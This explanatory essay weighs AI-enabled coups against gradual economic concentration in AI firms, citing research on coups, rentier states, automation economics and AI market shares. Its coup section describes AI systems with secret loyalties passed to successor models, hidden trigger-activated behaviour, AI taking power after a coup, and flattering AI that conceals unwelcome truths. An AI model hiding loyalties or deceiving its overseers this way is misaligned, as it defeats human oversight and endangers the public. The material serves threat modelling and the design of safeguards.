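# Is gradual concentration of economic power in AI firms as dangerous as an AI-enabled coup?

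## What is an AI-enabled coup, and how does it differ from gradual concentration?

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of a state's top offices by a small group. In an AI-enabled coup, advanced artificial intelligence makes it possible for one person or a few people to take over a state illegitimately, because AI systems do much of the work for which earlier plotters needed soldiers, officials and supporters. In gradual economic concentration, the firms that own AI slowly build up wealth and market power until these give them political power as well, without anyone seizing the state. Either process could end in extreme power concentration, where a small group makes the important decisions and everyone else can no longer contest them.

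### Power, markets and money

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They set three conditions for the extreme case: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can reverse it, which researchers call lock-in. A very rich company that people can still tax, sue, regulate or break up meets at most the first condition.

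Market concentration, a rising capital share and the loss of political power each need separate evidence, though writing on AI and power often conflates them. Market concentration means that a few firms hold most of the sales or capacity in one market, and it is high in AI. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's products made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI.

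The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. It could rise in an economy of small competing firms if machines replaced labour in all of them, and it could stay flat while one company took over the chip market.

A democracy can collapse without any technology firm playing a part. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at the research institute Forethought, gives the example of Venezuela in episode 46 of the AXRP podcast. It was a fairly healthy democracy in the twentieth century, but its head of state removed one check after another, and by 2020 most observers called the country authoritarian. Anyone who argues that AI firms' wealth endangers democracy therefore has to show how that wealth could lead to political control. Stead and Hobbs suggest that a firm may be able to dictate terms to governments that cannot do without its computing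 infrastructure.

### Intent and speed

The words "coup" and "gradual" make the difference between the two risks look like one of pace. Rose Hadshar, in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, thinks pace matters less than whether anyone is trying to bring the outcome about. Hadshar sorts the scenarios on a two-by-two grid. One axis asks whether concentrated power ends up with humans or with AI systems, the other whether someone sought it or it emerged unplanned. The main scenarios fit the grid roughly like this:

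| | Power ends with humans | Power ends with AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone seeks it** | AI-enabled coup | Takeover by AI systems whose goals their developers did not intend |
| **Nobody plans it** | Gradual economic concentration | Gradual disempowerment, the unplanned loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation |

Hadshar treats both axes as spectrums and sees little use in drawing exact boundaries. She also doubts that the right-hand column always describes concentration, since power could pass to many AI systems without a small group of them being in charge.

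Two of her own examples test the claim about intent. In one, a cabal of politicians follows a ten-year plan to wear down a democracy, install a dictatorship and then seize power over the rest of the world. This is slow, but it belongs near the deliberate end of the axis because at every stage there are people with a plan, whom a court can try or a party can expel. If AI makes the plan work, it is an AI-enabled coup, however long it takes. In the other example, AI systems with extraordinary powers of persuasion arrive before any defence against them. Competitors release them because they fail to agree not to, and within months most people can no longer tell what is true or act in their own interests. Nobody intended that outcome, so there is no plotter to arrest. It is closest to gradual disempowerment, even though it happens quickly, and is neither a coup nor gradual economic concentration.

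A commenter replied that any system that survives seeks power in some sense, and that the axis should measure time. Hadshar conceded that "emergent" was a vague word and that intent and speed tend to go together, but she still asked whether some actor is consciously trying to concentrate power. That seems the right question for choosing remedies, because laws and audits aimed at conspirators do nothing about a race that no one controls. Speed still matters because it determines how much time there is to respond.

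People can also form the intent to seize power later. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) expect the most plausible plotters to start out wanting much less power than a coup would give them. An executive who only wants to beat a rival firm is in the bottom row of the grid, but could move to the top row after seeing an opportunity to seize power.

### Why coups have needed so many people

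Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and each of these groups can refuse. Davidson draws his account of how plotters get round this from the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* treats a military coup as a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each decides what to do based on what they expect the others to do. A regime that everyone dislikes can therefore survive for years because everyone expects everyone else to defend it.

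The plotters must reverse that expectation. They occupy a few important buildings, capture a radio station, and announce, without too much exaggeration, that the senior generals support them. Sometimes they call the top commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, the commanders take the silence as evidence of support. A minority can win this way because the majority may never learn how many others oppose the coup. In 1967, 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

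A group that seizes power in a coup may still be unable to keep it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The soldiers could not run the country without people who no longer wanted to cooperate.

The main count of coups comes from Powell and Thyne (2011), *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, which recorded almost three dozen in the last decade of that period. A later analysis of the same data, *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, counts 491 attempts worldwide since 1950 across more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about one attempt for every 25 country-years. Roughly half succeeded, which under Powell's rule means the plotters held power for at least seven days. Bolivia had the most attempts with 23, followed by Argentina with 20 and Sudan with 17.

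Coups are rare in established democracies, where Davidson and colleagues say even failed attempts are uncommon. They place most coups in states that mix democracy with autocracy. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* offers two explanations: officers have less reason to remove a leader by force when voters can do it, and a coup against a full democracy brings sanctions and isolation.

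This record is less reassuring than it looks because Powell and Thyne count only attempts by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. Their definition excludes executive coups, or self-coups, in which a president dismantles the courts and the legislature. It also excludes a company taking over a state from outside. Davidson thinks mature democracies have lately looked much weaker against executive coups than against military ones, and cites Hungary and Venezuela. Company-led coups have almost no precedent beyond the "banana republics", poor countries where rich American fruit companies arranged coups.

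### Three ways AI could replace the accomplices

Davidson and colleagues wrote about AI that outperforms the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They identify three risk factors, each of which makes a plotter less dependent on other people.

**Singular loyalty** means that an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that openly obey one leader. In the armed forces, this might begin when a crisis prompts a rushed purchase of autonomous weapons. Developers might train the weapons to follow both the law and the head of state without anyone settling which comes first when the two conflict. Davidson thinks current American law might even allow building robots that simply obey the commander-in-chief, although he believes this would go against the spirit of the Constitution. In government, loyal systems could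 replace civil servants who would have resigned, stalled or talked to the press. Davidson argues that the loyalty of a tenth of the armed forces would be enough for a coup if the rest were built to take no action in a constitutional crisis.

A **secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. A head of state has little need for one because they can demand obedience in public, but a company executive can't, and would have to hide the loyalty from customers, auditors and most colleagues. Davidson and colleagues worry most that once AI systems build their successors, a compromised generation could pass its loyalty on to the next, and a later system with that loyalty could end up in military equipment that inspectors have approved. Researchers have already shown in experiments that a model can hide a trained behaviour until a chosen signal appears.

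This looks hard to do in practice. Davidson points out that a test invented five years later could expose the tampering in any stored copy of the model, and that a modern military would run on hundreds of different specialised systems, each with its own reviewers. He sees both as reasons for hope about company-led coups in particular.

With **exclusive access**, a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else, and they don't need to tamper with it or deploy it across the state. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading AI developers to shrink as frontier costs rise about 2.5-fold a year, and governments might merge the remaining ones for security reasons. The largest effect could come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress becomes very fast. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months of fully automated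 research, software improvements alone would produce as much progress as recently took three years. A four-month lead would then be about as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Access could narrow further within each company, since security rules that keep employees away from dangerous capabilities may not apply to the chief executive.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the number of leading AI developers will shrink. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that more than twenty groups have trained models near the top of the cost range since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to the frontier with relatively little computing power. They judge these trends weaker than those favoring fewer developers. Their argument still applies, though less strongly, if several developers compete, because an executive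 or an official could still exploit a strong position.

These factors reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access can ask the AI how to get loyal systems adopted, or use it to conceal a secret loyalty, and secretly loyal systems can give poor advice to everyone except the person they serve. Davidson and colleagues describe several routes to power. Armed forces might obey the wrong person because they were designed to or because of a hidden loyalty, an attacker might hack them, or a small group might secretly build a rival force. AI might also make a conventional executive coup easier by helping with surveillance, propaganda and the search for legal loopholes.

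### How many AI workers by 2030?

Much of the argument relies on numerical estimates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2030. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but in practice a company gets around 40% of that. The total is 8 × 10²² operations per second, which they round to 10²³. They divide this by the computation a human brain performs, which published estimates put between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. An AI system can also work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American worker works about 1,800, so each copy counts as nearly five people.

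| | If the brain is costly to match | If the brain is cheap to match |
|---|---|---|
| Company's computing power (operations per second) | 10²³ | 10²³ |
| One human brain (operations per second) | 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ |
| AI copies running at once | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Equivalent full-time human workers | 5 million | 50 billion |

The estimate assumes that AI gets as much done per operation as a human brain and that the company uses all its chips to run copies. It ranges from five million to fifty billion workers. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. Fifty billion workers would be 2,500 times as many, while five million would be a quarter as many, though still a huge workforce for one company. Davidson and colleagues write that such a company could outdo the world's present effort in military research or strategic planning by orders of magnitude. This claim depends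 on the upper part of the range, or on AI being more skilled than the average worker. They favour the upper part for two reasons, though neither is conclusive. Recent progress suggests to them that the lower estimates of the brain's computation are closer to the truth, and developers can save computation by sending easy requests to small models.

### Safeguards and objections

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules, ways to enforce them, and a wider spread of capabilities. Developers would train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties, and would write similar limits into their contracts with governments. Independent auditors would check for secret loyalties, with full access to the model, its training data and the code. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers whose products do not all derive from one developer's models. They would also let no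 single person command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and would keep an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. Governments would avoid merging AI development into one national project unless other dangers left no choice.

An obvious worry is that the people these rules restrain are also best placed to remove them. A president can dismiss inspectors, and a chief executive can overrule a security team. Davidson and colleagues accept this but reply that some safeguards are outside any one leader's control (a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself), and that a leader who removes established, well-argued protections spends time and loses allies doing so. They also expect many would-be plotters to be opportunists, who would act on an easy opening but never set out to create one. This is their best reply, and it supports modest safeguards even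 against leaders who could defeat them with effort. They also hope that leaders will back strong protections because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This is less convincing, because the heads of the leading AI companies and of the most powerful states already have a fair idea who that will be.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, argued that a plotter would have trouble trusting the AI. Anyone who builds a secretly loyal system has shown that AI can hide its aims, and should wonder whether it is hiding some from them too. An executive who is 95% sure of the system still runs a 5% risk that the AI will take control itself, and already has a comfortable life to lose. Davidson answered that a company could keep its most searching tests out of training, so that the results would be real evidence about the system's goals. He added that a company willing to sell the model to the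 public has already accepted most of the risk. Filan countered that a coup also requires pushing the AI into armies and ministries faster than the company otherwise would. Davidson agreed, and said that worry about misaligned AI would make some plotters hesitate.

However, it protects only against plotters who worry that the AI might not be aligned. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals it is meant to pursue, and a would-be dictator needs a system aligned to their own goals. If the dictator wrongly believes the system is aligned, the coup may still succeed at first, and the AI may take power afterwards.

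The remaining objection is that none of this was possible when Davidson and colleagues published in April 2025. They acknowledged that all three risk factors require AI far more capable than the systems of that time, and that singular and secret loyalties also require governments and armies to have deployed it widely. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for human-level AI ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition, whereas several company leaders expected it within about ten years. Davidson and colleagues argued for starting work early because coup-enabling capabilities could arrive quickly and good rules take years to write.

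Some of the conditions have changed since then. In early 2025, a lab's staff could use models only months ahead of those available to the public; OpenAI had demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still had not released it the following April. By late 2026, the leading labs again have models stronger than any they have released, and AI does a growing share of their research, which Davidson and colleagues expected to turn a small lead into a large one. Progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Davidson had predicted that order, and expected skill at political strategy to come later because it offers no such quick feedback. Armed forces are expanding their drone programmes, but no major power has an army that could take a capital on one person's order without human soldiers. Exclusive access is therefore the risk factor closest to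 present conditions, and the one that depends least on anyone having planned a coup.

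## How could AI shift power away from most people without a coup?

Most people have some hold over governments and companies because both depend on them. People do the work, pay taxes, serve in the army and buy what firms sell, and they can threaten to stop. The argument that AI could end this without a coup has four steps:

1. AI systems learn to do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people.
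2. Firms and governments that adopt these systems outcompete those that keep people on, so the replacement goes ahead even if nobody wants the overall result.
3. People lose the leverage that work, taxes and soldiering gave them. A strike no longer hurts an employer, the treasury lives on the profits of AI firms, and the army runs on machines that don't refuse orders.
4. Institutions that no longer need people gradually stop serving them.

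*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed version of this argument. It argues that step one would break with history, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and people moved to work machines couldn't do. American workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century. For step three, the paper draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers.

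Step four is the hardest to establish, since citizens would still have the vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections may matter less than a government's everyday need for citizens' cooperation, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Their claim is also hard to test, because there is no society without that need to compare against.

### Who would gain?

Kulveit and colleagues fear that all humans could lose influence, including those who own AI firms or run governments. In Hadshar's grid, power would pass to AI systems without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues trace this to feedback between the economy, culture and the state. For example, AI firms use their profits to lobby governments and sway public opinion, which brings looser rules and more profit. AI systems could also keep spreading an ideology that ruins its human followers, where such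 an ideology used to die out with them.

Protecting people from AI's effects in one area can weaken their position in another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. The income covers people's basic needs, but they now depend on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. If the government also regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they know.

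People could live comfortably for a long time while losing power. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment: people grow richer, but their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities.

Drago and Laine (2025), in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil because it takes immense capital to develop and a few companies and states will probably control it. They expect the winners to be AI developers, chip makers, energy companies, landowners and the governments that tax them. These winners would lose their reason to invest in everyone else, which Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse. In their example, parents may always prefer a human teacher, but a government that earns nothing from educated workers has little reason to pay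 for the school.

Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that the curse has begun if corporate taxes in ordinary economies came to supply as large a share of state revenue as oil does in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). In 2022, the average corporate tax share in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 11.5%.

Drago and Laine expect several competing powers rather than a single winner, partly because they think AI will advance too gradually for the first mover to gain a decisive lead. Competition could make matters worse, since a country that taxes its AI firms to support its citizens might fall behind one that doesn't. As a precedent, they point to the ancient world, where bronze was scarce, so a small elite with chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron later armed whole armies and spread power more widely, and AI might reverse that change.

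### What happened in countries with oil?

Rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens' work, are the closest thing to a test of whether governments look after people because they need them. If so, oil income should make governments treat their people worse.

A government that gets its money from natural resources rather than its people's work sometimes still provides for them. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality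 was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog explain Oman's generosity by the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove that threat.

Two countries can't settle the matter, and simple comparisons across many countries can mislead because oil producers may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) tried to avoid this problem by following countries over time, with data going back to 1800. Of the 53 countries they studied that relied on oil or minerals, eight became less democratic as resource income rose, 19 became more democratic, and the results for the other 26 were inconclusive. Statistical models of 163 countries, which accounted for fixed differences between them, also showed no general tendency for resource income to weaken democracy.

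In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They object that most of those two centuries provide no information about oil, because no country produced even $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. They also point out that tracking only oil states leaves out the comparison group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other states democratized much more.

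| Period | How often countries became democracies |
|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | Oil producers and other countries at almost the same rate |
| After 1980 | Other countries at more than twice the rate of oil producers |
| After 1980, counting only producers of $500 or more per person | Other countries at five times the rate of oil producers |

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross admit that they lack the data on nationalisation to prove this explanation.

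Their estimates are also modest and somewhat sensitive to the date chosen for the change. With a 1980 date, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years, and with a 1984 date, it lowers the score by 4.7 points. Even so, their argument is stronger, because the effect of a treatment can't be judged without an untreated group. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, likewise found robust evidence across the wider literature that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

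This supports only part of the intelligence curse argument. Oil helps dictators survive, but Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect on countries that are already democracies. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts. Its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse but doubt that many countries could build them in time.

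The oil curse appeared when governments took the profits from oil. Andersen and Ross find no strong evidence of it before then, when foreign companies kept the profits. This history is therefore a reason to worry about governments that live on AI revenue. It gives much less support to the fear that AI firms will gain political power by keeping the money.

Norway's success is only limited reassurance, though, because Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs people to run its hospitals, ministries and army. A state whose machines did all of that would need its citizens less than any oil state has.

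### Would anyone stay in charge?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. When wages disappear, the income goes to the people who own the companies and data centres. If AI systems did earn wages, firms could keep making copies until the pay barely covered the cost of running them, leaving the AI little to save. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50%. Since people would still have the money, they would decide what culture the AI produced.

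Davidson makes a similar case about the state. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI systems tell them the truth, they will learn that they are about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on a response. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among humans. He thinks all humans could lose power even after developers learn to make AI pursue its operators' goals, but guesses that this is "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. The guess came from a couple of days' work on the paper, and it doesn't compare the likelihood of coups with that of AI firms gaining power through wealth.

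Jan Kulveit commented on Davidson's post that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Taxes and the incomes they pay for also depend on the state, so people would rely on it for everything just as it stops needing them. Davidson objected that property already depends entirely on the state. A commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf replied that someone with a job can recover from losing their savings, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is a good answer for ordinary people, but it doesn't show that the owners of AI firms, who would have far more influence over the state, would also lose their property.

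Kulveit also distinguishes formal power from real power. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say over the rates or the spending. Shareholders and presidents could end up in the same position. Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose their powers unnoticed. Charles I lost a war with Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. The British case shows that people can keep formal power after losing real power, but it is poor evidence that this happens without conflict.

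Much of the disagreement is about whose goals a government's AI systems would pursue. Kulveit expects them to serve the institution. If they served the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist that. If they served the institution, officials would approve decisions that none of them really made, and no individual would be in control. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's instructions, or why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue its stated purposes, such as protecting its people.

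In his post, Davidson had already tried to build the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop offering systems that tell unwelcome truths about the industry. Eventually even the people in charge have no adviser who would warn them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

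Davidson has a stronger case than Kulveit about what would happen to the people at the top, because Kulveit has not described a plausible sequence of events in which all of them lose control. Most people's prospects depend much less on which of them is right, because someone with no capital and no job would have little power whether a few hundred owners ran the economy or nobody did.

### Who would own the machines?

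Davidson's premise that income would go to owners of capital is close to what economists find when they model full automation. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why this hasn't happened already. Until now, production has needed both capital and labour. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, the return on each one falls and workers become more valuable. This has helped keep capital's share of income in rich countries between 20 and 40%. If robots can use the hammers, this effect no longer limits capital's share, which rises towards 100%.

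Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, reaches a similar result for an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages need not vanish, because they settle at the cost of the computing power that would do the same job, but labour's share of income falls towards zero. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive a condition that determines whether capital owners end up with all income, so automation alone does not guarantee that outcome. Trammell and Patel add that labour's share could rise if labour remains essential for even a few important goods.

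The next question is which humans own the capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures for the United States:

| What people hold | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| All wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in public companies | Over 0.9 |

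About 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Housing makes up roughly half the wealth of the poorer 50% of the population, and it does little to help build robots or data centres. Private companies, whose shares most people can't buy, have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95 after full automation. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

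The gap between rich and poor countries could also last. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing machines for workers who lacked them. Trammell and Patel credit the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with observing that this method fails once machines can run without workers.

Kulveit returned to the dispute in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. He criticises, among other work, Trammell's essay and *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. Economists, he argues, usually assume that property is secure and that only humans consume, and AI could overturn both assumptions. He calculates that an analysis resting on ten assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, holds in only 0.6% of possible worlds. The percentages are invented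 and the calculation treats the assumptions as independent, so it proves little. His point about property is more serious, because the proposed remedies need governments that still answer to people who own almost nothing. Trammell and Patel regard a steep worldwide tax on capital as essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality, and Bond and Kremens favour a basic income paid for by taxes.

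### Could one firm outgrow the world?

In Trammell and Patel's argument, inequality grows because some owners save more and earn higher returns year after year. A single company's share of world output can compound in the same way. If an AI firm produces 1% of world output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%, the ratio of its output to everyone else's rises each year by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. That ratio starts at 1 to 99, so the firm reaches half of world output after ln 99 / ln 1.26, or about 20 years, and 99% after about another 20.

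| Year | Firm's output | Everyone else's output | Firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 14 | 133 | 9% |
| 20 | 190 | 179 | 52% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 240 | 92% |
| 40 | 36,119 | 323 | 99% |

In this example, everyone outside the firm becomes too small a part of the economy to influence it, even though nobody gets poorer. The firm takes nothing from them, and they produce more than three times as much after 40 years as at the start. This is the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

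The result holds only if the gap in growth rates lasts for decades. At 10% growth, the firm would need 70 years to reach a half share. If rivals copied its methods after ten years and then grew as fast, its share would stay at about 9%. Young companies have often overtaken established ones in this way, although Trammell and Patel expect fewer new fortunes to displace old ones once investors own the machines that act as entrepreneurs.

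Suppliers could also slow the firm's growth. While it needs other people's land, energy, chips or labour, they can raise their prices and take part of the gains. By year 30, the rest of the world is too small to buy most of what the firm makes, so it could keep growing only by using its own output to build more factories and computers, or by trading with other automated businesses. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually run this way, without human consumers.

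Governments could also tax the firm or spread its shares among the public. A tax that cut the firm's growth from 30% to 15% would delay the halfway point from year 20 to about year 42, or later if recipients invested the money. Public shareholding would spread the income even if the firm kept growing, though small shareholders might have little say in how managers used the firm's power. A government could also break up the firm, which would probably be much easier in year 10, when it produces less than a tenth of world output, than in year 30, when it produces more than nine-tenths.

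## How much power do AI firms have now, and what limits it?

No AI firm is anywhere near the size of the hypothetical company that grew to half of world output. But a few companies control things that the rest of the industry cannot operate without. The danger depends largely on how many suppliers, rivals and governments can still refuse them.

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share of a market and add up the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the layers of the AI industry on this one scale, mostly with figures for 2025:

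| Layer | Who leads | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, by use on one platform | Largest provider has 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Three firms have 74% | 2,030 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | Largest of three firms has about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC has 90% | 8,100 |
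| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML has 100% | about 10,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic compete in the least concentrated market in the table. The near-monopolies are TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, but few people who worry about AI companies taking over have those firms in mind.

Akimitsu argues that a supplier like this has power mainly because it can withhold its product. If an input makes up 1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by about 1%, but a manufacturer that can't get the input can't make the chip. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States, which affected the AI firms.

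### Who has the chips?

Stead and Hobbs's 83% figure for Nvidia is a share of sales by value, which depends on how one prices the chips that Google makes for itself. The research group Epoch AI, which maintains a database of chip sales, explains in *AI Chip Sales* that it values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit, but has valued Google's at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. With that method, Nvidia's share of sales by value will be larger than its share of computing power.

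According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and chips it designed itself account for almost 4 million of them. That is about a fifth of the world's total, before counting chips from Amazon, AMD or Huawei.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a bank's estimate that Nvidia's share was 98% in early 2024, but the estimate covered only graphics processors in data centres, which leaves out Google's chips. The drop from 98% to 83% therefore doesn't show that Nvidia lost market share. The behaviour of Nvidia's customers is better evidence of pressure on the company. Fortune (2026) reported in May that several large buyers were developing their own chips, and called this and the arrival of rival chipmakers the first major challenge to Nvidia's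 dominance. Nvidia still expected about $91 billion in sales in the following quarter.

The other figure from Stead and Hobbs, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity, looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, those three plus Meta and Oracle, owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Microsoft also rents capacity from smaller firms, but probably not enough to bring the three companies' share above two-thirds.

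The two-thirds figure may come from a different measure, the cloud market, which covers business spending on all rented computing but leaves out what Google or Amazon use themselves. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives the three companies a combined 67%, citing Synergy Research Group, though the individual shares it lists (28%, 20% and 15%) add up to 63%. The lower number fits Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), which put the three at 63% in the third quarter of 2025 and 61% two years before. Newcomers can still enter the market. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, went from almost nothing to over $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, although that is only a little over 1% of the market.

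Most of this computing power does not belong to the companies with the best-known models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. An executive of either company who plotted a coup would therefore be running the AI in another company's data centres. Google, by contrast, has its own chips, data centres and models, as well as billions of users.

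### How much do the model developers compete?

AI firms compete hard on most measures. A June 2026 OECD policy brief counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% over the same period. Eight developers now each offer the best available performance at some price point, compared with two developers three years earlier, and they usually hold that position for only a few months.

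Some of the pressure on AI firms comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. OpenRouter's customers want to switch between models easily, so this figure probably overstates how competitive the wider market is. Shares of revenue can also differ greatly from shares of use on such a platform. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that OpenAI and Microsoft together took 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, nearly all of it for OpenAI's technology.

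Frontier model releases are concentrated in two countries. In Akimitsu's 2025 sample of 164 frontier models, Chinese organisations released 79, American organisations released 68, and organisations from all other countries released the remaining 17. A government in Europe or Africa may therefore still depend on China or the United States, even if AI firms compete fiercely.

### Why the competition might not last

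Training a model is expensive, but serving each additional customer costs little. If a developer spends $10 billion on a model and $50 a year running it for each customer, its average cost per customer in the first year is $150 with 100 million customers and $60 with a billion. A firm with a billion customers can therefore charge prices that would bankrupt one with 100 million. One model can also write code, plan holidays and check medical records, so a firm that has paid for it can enter many industries cheaply. Economists call these advantages economies of scale and of scope.

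Korinek and Vipra's main worry is that the fixed cost keeps rising. Spending on computation for frontier models roughly tripled each year over the 15 years before they wrote. Suppose, for example, that all customers together pay $120 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. If each developer must spend $10 billion a year on training, twelve can break even. If the training cost then triples each year while the surplus from customers only doubles, eight can break even a year later and five the year after. If the surplus grows faster than the training cost, more developers can break even over time. Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know which will grow faster.

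Low prices are weak evidence for or against market power. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, many observers thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which left little to pay for training. Many social network and search engine firms also lost money for years in the hope of outlasting their competitors, and those that survived then raised their profits. The analogy is imperfect because a social network becomes more useful to people when their friends join it, while a chatbot is about as useful to someone whose friends use a different one. Data from users helps developers improve their models, but if each extra batch helps less than the last, firms that are behind can catch up.

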